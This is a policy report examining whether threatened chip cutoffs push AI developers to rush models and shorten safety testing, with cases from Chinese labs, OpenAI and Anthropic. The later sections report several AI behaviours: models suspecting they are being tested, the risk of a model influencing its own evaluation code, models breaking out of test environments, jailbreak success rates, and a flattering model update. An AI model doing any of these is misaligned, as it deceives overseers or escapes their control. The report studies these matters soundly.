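Huawei does not seem to have also moved up its product releases. Its next flagship phone, the Mate 40, came out in late October 2020, a month later in the year than its predecessor, although the pandemic may have contributed to that. The stockpile sustained the phone business only briefly, and Huawei's revenue fell by about 29 percent in 2021.

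AI developers also ordered chips early when they feared new US export controls. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about 100,000 Nvidia A800 chips, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2024. The new controls came two months later, and The Wall Street Journal then reported that Nvidia might have to cancel up to $5 billion of Chinese orders for 2024. Ordering early protected these companies only if the chips arrived before the controls took effect. In the first three months of 2025, Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips, and in April the US stopped those sales too.

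These purchases are fairly good evidence that companies expected to lose their supply and acted on it. The amounts overstate the effect, though, because demand for AI was growing quickly and the companies would have bought many chips anyway. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's capital spending rose by 527 percent to 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. Part of that increase may be delayed spending rather than a rush to beat the November rule, because the figure a year earlier was only about 13 billion yuan and Tencent had explained its low spending in 2025 by the limited availability of AI chips.

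A stockpile can also reduce the pressure to hurry. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had acquired about 10,000 A100s before the 2022 controls, apparently for its own research rather than out of fear of a ban. DeepSeek therefore had a good fallback when it started work in 2023, because no later rule would stop it using those chips.

### Renting, economising and switching

Some companies that could not import chips took their work abroad. The Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 60 hard drives of training data, to use Nvidia chips in a rented data centre. Others used the chips they had more efficiently. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100, so DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication while the rest kept calculating.

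In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend. It had gone back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only for inference (running a finished model). A developer rushing to beat a cutoff would have had little reason to attempt such a difficult switch mid-project.

By late 2026, DeepSeek was serving a model at scale on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December the company published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950, and said the system was already handling substantial customer traffic. In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and half got the first token of a reply within 277 milliseconds.

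These figures depend heavily on reusing earlier calculations. According to DeepSeek's own data, reported in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), calculations for 97.2 percent of the input were already stored. Each chip handled about 930,000 input tokens per second including the stored portion, but only 26,000 without it. Reuse is a sensible way to save computing, but the same chip would process a customer's new documents much more slowly.

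The announcement also does not mention training. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, wrote in October that DeepSeek could not buy the computing power it needed, and expected the company to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or perhaps 2027. After the November rule, Tencent's executives also distinguished between inference and training. Its strategy chief, James Mitchell, told analysts that inference could run on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips, while its president, Martin Lau, said the next Hunyuan model would take longer to train.

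A company in this position has a good fallback because it can still earn money from its existing models after losing Nvidia's chips. But domestic chips also depend on foreign suppliers. Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers after the rule. Even so, Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers.

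Some investment shrank or stalled. Reuters reported that Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that lenders delayed or reviewed four loans worth $7.8 billion for Asian data centres that serve Chinese companies. Oil companies in unstable countries responded similarly when most of their spending was still ahead.

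### A threat against one company

Most of these rules affected all Chinese developers at once, but in July 2026 the US singled out Moonshot. Four days after the company launched its Kimi K3 model on 17 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that companies that stole American technology through distillation could face sanctions and be added to the Entity List. The next day, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports these events and Moonshot's denial that K3 owed its performance to distillation.

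K3 was already out, so this threat cannot have hastened its release. By late August, Moonshot was reportedly negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to offer K3 on their cloud platforms in return for up to 30 percent of the revenue. Such deals would have given three large American companies a stake in K3's survival, whether or not Moonshot intended them as protection.

Moonshot also looked for more chips. In early November, CNBC reported that Moonshot had tried to rent at least 8,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Europe (Dobler, 2026, *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa*). That is about 24 times as many as the new rule would soon let a data centre provide to Chinese companies without a licence. Bloomberg, citing documents that Moonshot disputes, reported that the company had also signed a deal for 32 servers in China with banned Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026,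 *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). In the week of the new rule, Moonshot dropped its deal for chips in Indonesia, two people told The Information (*China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*).

None of these reports describes Moonshot moving up the release of its next model. Based on insiders' estimates, KIberblick projects that if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, Kimi K4 will not come out until mid-2027, about a year after K3.

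Moonshot might still have pushed its staff to work faster or test less without bringing any date forward, because chip shortages can cancel out the time saved by rushing. To detect such a rush, an outsider would need Moonshot's internal plan from before July and a record of which tests it had meant to run.

### Safety results before and after a shock

Developers usually describe their tests in the technical papers that accompany their models. These papers are a crude measure of testing, because a company can test a model and publish nothing, but they let us compare the same developer before and after a supply shock.

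| Developer | Shock | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Entity List, January 2025 | Its June 2024 paper reports results on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions | Its August 2025 paper on GLM-4.5 reports results on SafetyBench again |
| DeepSeek | H20 ban, April 2025 | The V3 and original R1 papers report no safety tests | An expanded R1 paper in *Nature*, September 2025, includes a safety evaluation |
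| Moonshot | H20 ban, April 2025 | Its January 2025 paper on Kimi k1.5 reports no safety tests | Its July 2025 paper on Kimi K2 compares how K2 and rival models withstand attacks |
| Alibaba | H20 ban, April 2025 | The Qwen2 paper reports safety tests; the Qwen2.5 paper does not | The Qwen3 paper reports none; in September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, which screens for unsafe content |

Zhipu is the clearest comparison because the US put it on the Entity List by name, with immediate effect. It kept publishing the same kind of test. DeepSeek and Moonshot published more after the H20 ban than before it. Alibaba's papers had already become thinner by December 2024, four months before the ban.

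DeepSeek's earlier papers show little connection between the timing of supply cutoffs and the safety work it reported. In January 2024, less than three months after the US stopped sales of the H800, DeepSeek described a 20-person team that had written 2,400 safety questions for its first large model. Its V3 paper, at the end of that year, described nothing comparable. If a recent cutoff led DeepSeek to neglect safety, one would expect the earlier paper to describe less safety work than the later one.

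The improvements have other explanations too. DeepSeek added information about safety to the R1 paper in response to comments from *Nature*'s outside reviewers. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, had also promised in December 2024 to test their models for risks and be more open about safety. The tests are fairly limited, since they mostly check whether a model gives harmful or illegal answers rather than how much it could help a skilled person build a weapon or break into a computer network.

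Outside testers found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on R1 using an automated attack, and R1 answered all of them. In September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. That gap is too wide to dismiss on the grounds that the center is part of a government that competes with China.

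Neither result shows that DeepSeek's safeguards got worse after a chip ban. In Cisco's test, Meta's Llama 3.1 failed 96 percent of the time, although Meta had no trouble buying Nvidia chips. OpenAI's o1-preview failed 26 percent of the time. The difference between these two American companies suggests that how well a model's safeguards work depends heavily on its developer's priorities.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, also recorded some improvement in its AI Safety Index. DeepSeek and Zhipu both rose from an overall F in the summer of 2025 to a D that winter, while Meta and xAI got a D both times. The institute revised its questions between the two editions, so the higher grades may partly reflect better information. Still, the two Chinese companies caught up with the two American ones in the same year that the US put Zhipu on the Entity List and interrupted H20 sales.

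The November 2026 rule is too recent for this kind of comparison. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the same week, according to Chan, so it must have done nearly all the work on the model before the rule.

### Why Chinese developers might test less anyway

Chinese rules give developers different priorities. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to pass a security assessment, and a technical standard issued in 2024 calls for at least 2,000 test questions, many of them about political content or discrimination. A company may spend much effort on tests that foreign experts give it little credit for. The rules also make rushing harder to detect, because even a hurried developer must complete the required tests before serving Chinese users.

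Most leading Chinese developers also release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. This makes some safeguards less worthwhile, but it is a weak reason to skip tests, because a developer cannot recall a released model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker could achieve. Mistral, a French developer of open models that can buy Nvidia's best chips, has published far less about dangerous capabilities than OpenAI has. Open release and a small staff may explain more of the gap than chip controls do. DeepSeek reportedly had only about 200 employees when it released R1.

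Chinese developers may also have felt less urgency about safety because their models were behind. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested leading Chinese and American models for risks such as help with biological weapons. It concluded that none had crossed its red lines, but that some called for stronger precautions. This explanation is becoming less convincing, because Moonshot claimed that K3 could rival the best American models on some tasks. A developer that believes this about its own model needs to test it for the risks that come with such capabilities.

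Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote far more to research. Lin was not talking about safety, but safety research would have to compete with other research for the scarce chips that remained.

Chip controls seem more likely to weaken Chinese safety work by making chips scarce than by making developers rush, because companies openly describe the shortage and it has lasted for years. If scarcity is to blame, safety work should recover when a developer gets more chips, even if the US is threatening to take them away again. A developer that is rushing would instead use the extra chips to finish sooner.

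### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-known threat to an American developer's access to computing power. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused any such restrictions. On 27 February 2026, Hegseth responded by banning military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, and said he would label the company a supply-chain risk.

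Taken literally, the ban threatened Anthropic's computing supply, because Amazon and Google, which provide it, are both military contractors. Less than a week later, in early March, the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic, and chief executive Dario Amodei said the designation covered only the use of Claude in work on Pentagon contracts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft said they would keep offering Claude to other customers. In April, Anthropic announced larger computing deals with both Amazon and Google.

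In August a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld another version, issued under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic can lose government business as a result, but there is no sign that it has lost any chips or cloud service.

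On 24 February, three days before Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Pentagon officials had already been threatening the designation for about a week, so the dates alone do not rule out a connection, but companies do not usually rewrite their main safety policy in a week. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense to be bound by such promises while competitors raced ahead, which suggests that the change was a response to competition rather than to the threat.

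Anthropic was more cautious in its next major decision. In April it withheld its new Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. A company rushing to earn money before it lost its cloud providers would have had a strong reason to sell the model widely. No known change in Anthropic's safety practice can be tied to the threat to its supply.

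The dispute does show a more direct way for a supply threat to weaken safeguards. The Pentagon used the threat to press Anthropic to drop limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, but another developer might have agreed, weakening its safeguards without shortening its planning horizon or changing its schedule.

### Longer plans and later models

Evidence from China only partly supports the idea that threatened cutoffs shorten developers' planning horizons. Companies bought chips early because they expected to lose access to them, but many also began to plan further ahead. A person close to DeepSeek told 凤凰网 that working with domestic chipmakers was one of DeepSeek's priorities for the year (*DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量*, 2026). Ganglani reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects production of the company's own chips to increase in 2027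 or 2028, and says Alibaba will then be better able to set the pace of its new models. A company that expected a cutoff to end its business would not invest in chips that arrive years later.

The evidence that supply threats led developers to rush their schedules is weaker. Deliveries came earlier, but most of the model launches whose dates journalists could track were delayed. Small rushes may have gone unreported, because a launch quietly brought forward by two weeks is much harder to notice than one that misses its date. Published safety results did not fall after the supply shocks either, but there are too few of them to rule out a modest effect on tests that companies keep private.

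The deadline of 17 February 2027 offers a better test. Ninety days is long enough to train a model of V3's size on 2,048 chips, so a developer that rents many chips abroad could try to finish one more model before it loses access. Researchers could compare developers that depend on rented chips with DeepSeek, which is moving to Huawei's chips. They would need to know when each company finished training, how long it then tested the model, and what it had planned before 16 November. If only the companies facing the deadline shortened their tests, that would be the first direct evidence that a threatened cutoff leads developers to rush training and cut safety testing.

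## What AI companies did with safety testing when time was short

American AI companies have rarely had reason to fear losing their chips, but they have often worked towards launch dates with a rival close behind. Their conduct is therefore evidence about how tight schedules affect safety testing, but not about whether threatened supply cutoffs tighten schedules.

### One week for GPT-4o

In late 2023 OpenAI drew up its Preparedness Framework, rules for testing models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Its first big chance to apply them came with GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May 2024. According to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal reprinted, testers squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One person told the Post, "We basically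 failed at the process."

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team said a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted the schedule was tight.

The team had prepared for this by planning rehearsals in the weeks before the launch and booking human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also agreed on a back-up plan with executives in April. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested, so it could keep its launch date.

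Despite its preparation, the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the findings and advises OpenAI's leaders, to expect little time for analysis. In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the first results rested on incomplete data, and that a later analysis found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. OpenAI's published rating for persuasion was "medium", which its rules permitted. The mistake may have done no harm, but it is the kind we would expect if rushing is most harmful at the end of a review, as Carpenter and colleagues suspect it was at the FDA.

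### From six months to days

OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but now sometimes had less than a week. The Financial Times had spoken to eight people, and Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

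The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI spent those six months improving GPT-4 as well as testing it. It later released models more often, so each one tended to differ less from the last. OpenAI also told the Financial Times that automation had since made its evaluations faster. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework.

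One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. If that is typical, a week of automated tests will miss some problems, however efficiently a company runs them.

Lack of time does not explain every failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and began withdrawing it a few days later. OpenAI admitted that it had missed the fault before launch. It said that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it had no specific test for flattery and had relied on good results from its standard tests and a small user trial. Investigating the testers' concerns might have revealed the problem, but running the same tests for longer would not have.

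Anthropic gave early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, on 24 and 26 January 2026 and released the model on 5 February, according to the system card published with it. Apollo noticed that the model often said it might be in a test, decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic also disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 to repair the software used to evaluate the model "under time pressure", and warned that a misaligned model could exploit this to influence its own tests.

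Those twelve days would have produced more evidence if the model had not suspected it was being tested. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that such suspicion had become "just a daily fact" of working with AI models. A company that tests each new model for the same length of time may therefore learn less each time.

### Reports that came late

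Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a short report on a model's testing and limits, until 16 April. It said it had tested the model and would publish the details when the model left its experimental phase. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking an international promise to be open about safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and dated its model card 20 August. Before then, Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

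A company that publishes its safety testing report late may still have done all the tests on time. The structural genomics groups likewise put off writing papers without any loss of quality. But people had been using Grok 4 for six weeks before outsiders could read how xAI had tested it.

This shortcut is now harder to take because, since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. The law makes a missing report obvious, but a company can still comply by publishing a report on rushed tests.

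### Rules that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules let them relax their requirements if a competitor's safeguards are weaker. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The framework requires OpenAI to confirm that the rival has released such a system before weakening its own safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

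This last condition should stop two companies that both follow it from undercutting each other step by step. But it still allows a large drop in safeguards if a third company releases a dangerous model with almost none. OpenAI could then justify having nearly as few, provided it thought its own model added little to the existing danger.

Anthropic's rules have changed more. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent measures. In the February 2026 version, it commits to delaying development if its leaders think both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. A company following this rule could keep going when it is behind. In a softer clause of its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind notes that some precautions have much less social value if other developers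 do not adopt them.

These clauses are reasonable if one company's caution makes no difference, but the company that decides whether it does also profits from releasing the model. The reasoning behind the clauses resembles that in the "suicide region", where developers go ahead because they are sure someone else will.

OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival has released, so fear of losing chips would not trigger it. To cut corners, a developer facing a cutoff would have to break its rules openly, rewrite them, or follow them but do the required tests badly. Of the three, bad testing would be the hardest for outsiders to detect.

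### What insiders said in autumn 2026

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon wrote that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Coxon told Mills that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process".

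But Coxon also told Mills that they had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. The remark about cutting corners was a prediction. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, rather than on release tests. Coxon left two months before any Anthropic shares vested, which makes it more likely that the warning was sincere but doesn't show that Anthropic skipped tests.

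Senior people at Anthropic mostly accepted the criticism. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

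David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes an essay in The Atlantic in which Robinson argued that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

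Robinson's complaint went beyond deadlines. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes a passage arguing that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures are growing as systems become more capable. On this view, an extra month before each launch would help only if the company used it to look for faults it now expects to find afterwards.

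People who resign over safety are not a representative sample of employees, and those who stay have reasons to keep quiet. The three people who described the GPT-4o tests asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The most reliable evidence is what critics and companies both accept. In the GPT-4o case, both sides agreed that the tests took one week but disagreed about whether that was a failure.

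### Companies that waited

AI companies sometimes delay a release for safety testing despite competition. On 11 July 2025, the day Moonshot released its open model Kimi K2, OpenAI postponed its own open-weight model to run more safety tests. It released the model on 5 August. OpenAI had an unusually good reason to wait, since it could not recall the model after release.

Anthropic probably lost revenue by restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Most customers therefore waited about two months for a model of this class, which Anthropic could have sold them in April.

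That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, Fortune reports. They paused because the tests had become dangerous, though an outsider counting tests would have recorded a cut in safety work. Anthropic also paused some training, according to a September headline in Fortune. By early October, OpenAI had delayed a model release over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

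Most of these delays followed the discovery of a specific danger. Managers seem able to delay a launch when someone can show them what might go wrong, but testers need enough time to find the problem first.

Some insiders want to slow the whole industry instead. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a US think tank. In September, Amodei called for a slower race in an essay that Nolan (2026) covers in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

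In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete pause but proposes laws that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. This fits the race models in which a common rule sets a developer back much less than slowing down alone.

Amodei also proposes that the US maintain export controls while it seeks a safety agreement with China. IFP wants tighter chip controls, so that a larger American lead leaves more time to manage the risks. If threatened cutoffs make developers rush, this policy would give US developers more time for careful work partly by putting Chinese developers under more pressure.

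### What safety work costs

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules cost too little to matter in that race. It estimates the yearly budgets of two outside testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million, and assumes that a large company would spend $25 million on similar work. It estimates that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so $25 million of testing would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

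People at AI companies suggested 1 percent, ten times the earlier figure, because most of the burden comes from complexity, staff and delay. Outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1 percent. If the US could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, with these measures it could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

That estimate is plausible for money, but a developer facing a cutoff is short of time. Two months of testing take up 13 percent of the fifteen-month plan from the beginning. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme under which the US government has offered to test advanced models for up to 30 days before release. That could add another month if the company did not run its own tests at the same time.

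Skipping both months of testing would make the developer about 1.15 times as fast. To be 1.5 times as fast, as in the race models, it would have to save five months. Of the cases here, only GPT-4's testing lasted that long. If the chance of a cutoff were 5 percent a month and the developer had no fallback, it would accept a risk of about 10 percent to save two months, but only about 1 percent to save a week.

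In Han and colleagues' short race, lowering the speed gain from 1.5 to 1.15 reduces the accepted risk only from 78 to 71 percent, because even a narrow lead over a rival wins the whole prize. This may be why companies shorten their tests to save a few weeks when a competitor is close.

Testing may also delay a model's launch without delaying the next model, since the company can use its chips for another training run during testing. The delay matters more if the company needs revenue from the new model to pay for chips, or wants to use the model in its own research.

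Safety research needs far more computing power than release tests. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI, for use over four years. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reports that the team got about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI was gaining chips at the time, so safety research can evidently lose out on computing power even when the supply isn't threatened.

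### What goes first

More chips can speed up some tests but not others. A set of 500 tasks that take a model two hours each needs 1,000 hours on one machine and ten hours on 100. But when OpenAI and MIT studied how chatbot use affected loneliness and emotional dependence, they followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks, and more machines could not have shortened that time.

| Safety work | What limits its speed | How a hurried company could trim it |
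|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | Number of machines | Test an earlier version of the model |
| Long tasks for AI agents | Time the agent needs for each task | Try each task fewer times |
| Expert red-teaming | Experts' working hours | Skip follow-up on odd results |
| Outside evaluation | When the company hands over the model | Hand it over late |
| Studies with volunteers | Length of use under study | Run the study after launch |
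| Fixing faults | Retraining, then repeating the tests | Repeat only the test that failed |

A company would probably drop standard question sets last, because these tests are quick to run and readers expect the scores. Similarly, scientists in a hurry still planned nearly all their usual checks in Hill and Stein's survey. Follow-up work is more likely to be cut, because nobody outside the company knows that a tester asked for another week.

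A company can do some of the slow work of safety testing before a model is finished. OpenAI booked its evaluators before GPT-4o was ready, and a developer could recruit volunteers or write new tests while a model is still training. A company that learns of a cutoff a year ahead has time for this, so the cutoff is a weaker excuse if the company still tests the finished model for only a week.

### What auditors could see

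On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for all AI. The signatories agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Federal legislation may follow, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

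Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to check against.

An auditor who only confirms that a company has a testing procedure would have approved GPT-4o, because OpenAI completed its planned tests. To detect a rush, the auditor would need the original test plan, every later change to it, and the dates when testers received the final model and delivered their results. A record of the requests for more time that managers refused would also help. Auditors would have to collect these records before each launch, since a company can easily claim afterwards that a shortened plan was the one it always intended.

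Evaluators who work inside a company are more likely to hear about a refused request. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, and that the Accord advocates similar steps across the industry. These evaluators would still need permission to publish their findings or take them to someone who can delay a launch. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, which could delay a launch if it had the authority.

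The Accord's six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. None of the Chinese developers that may lose rented chips on 17 February 2027 has signed, so the Accord's auditors will not see how those companies test their models before the deadline.
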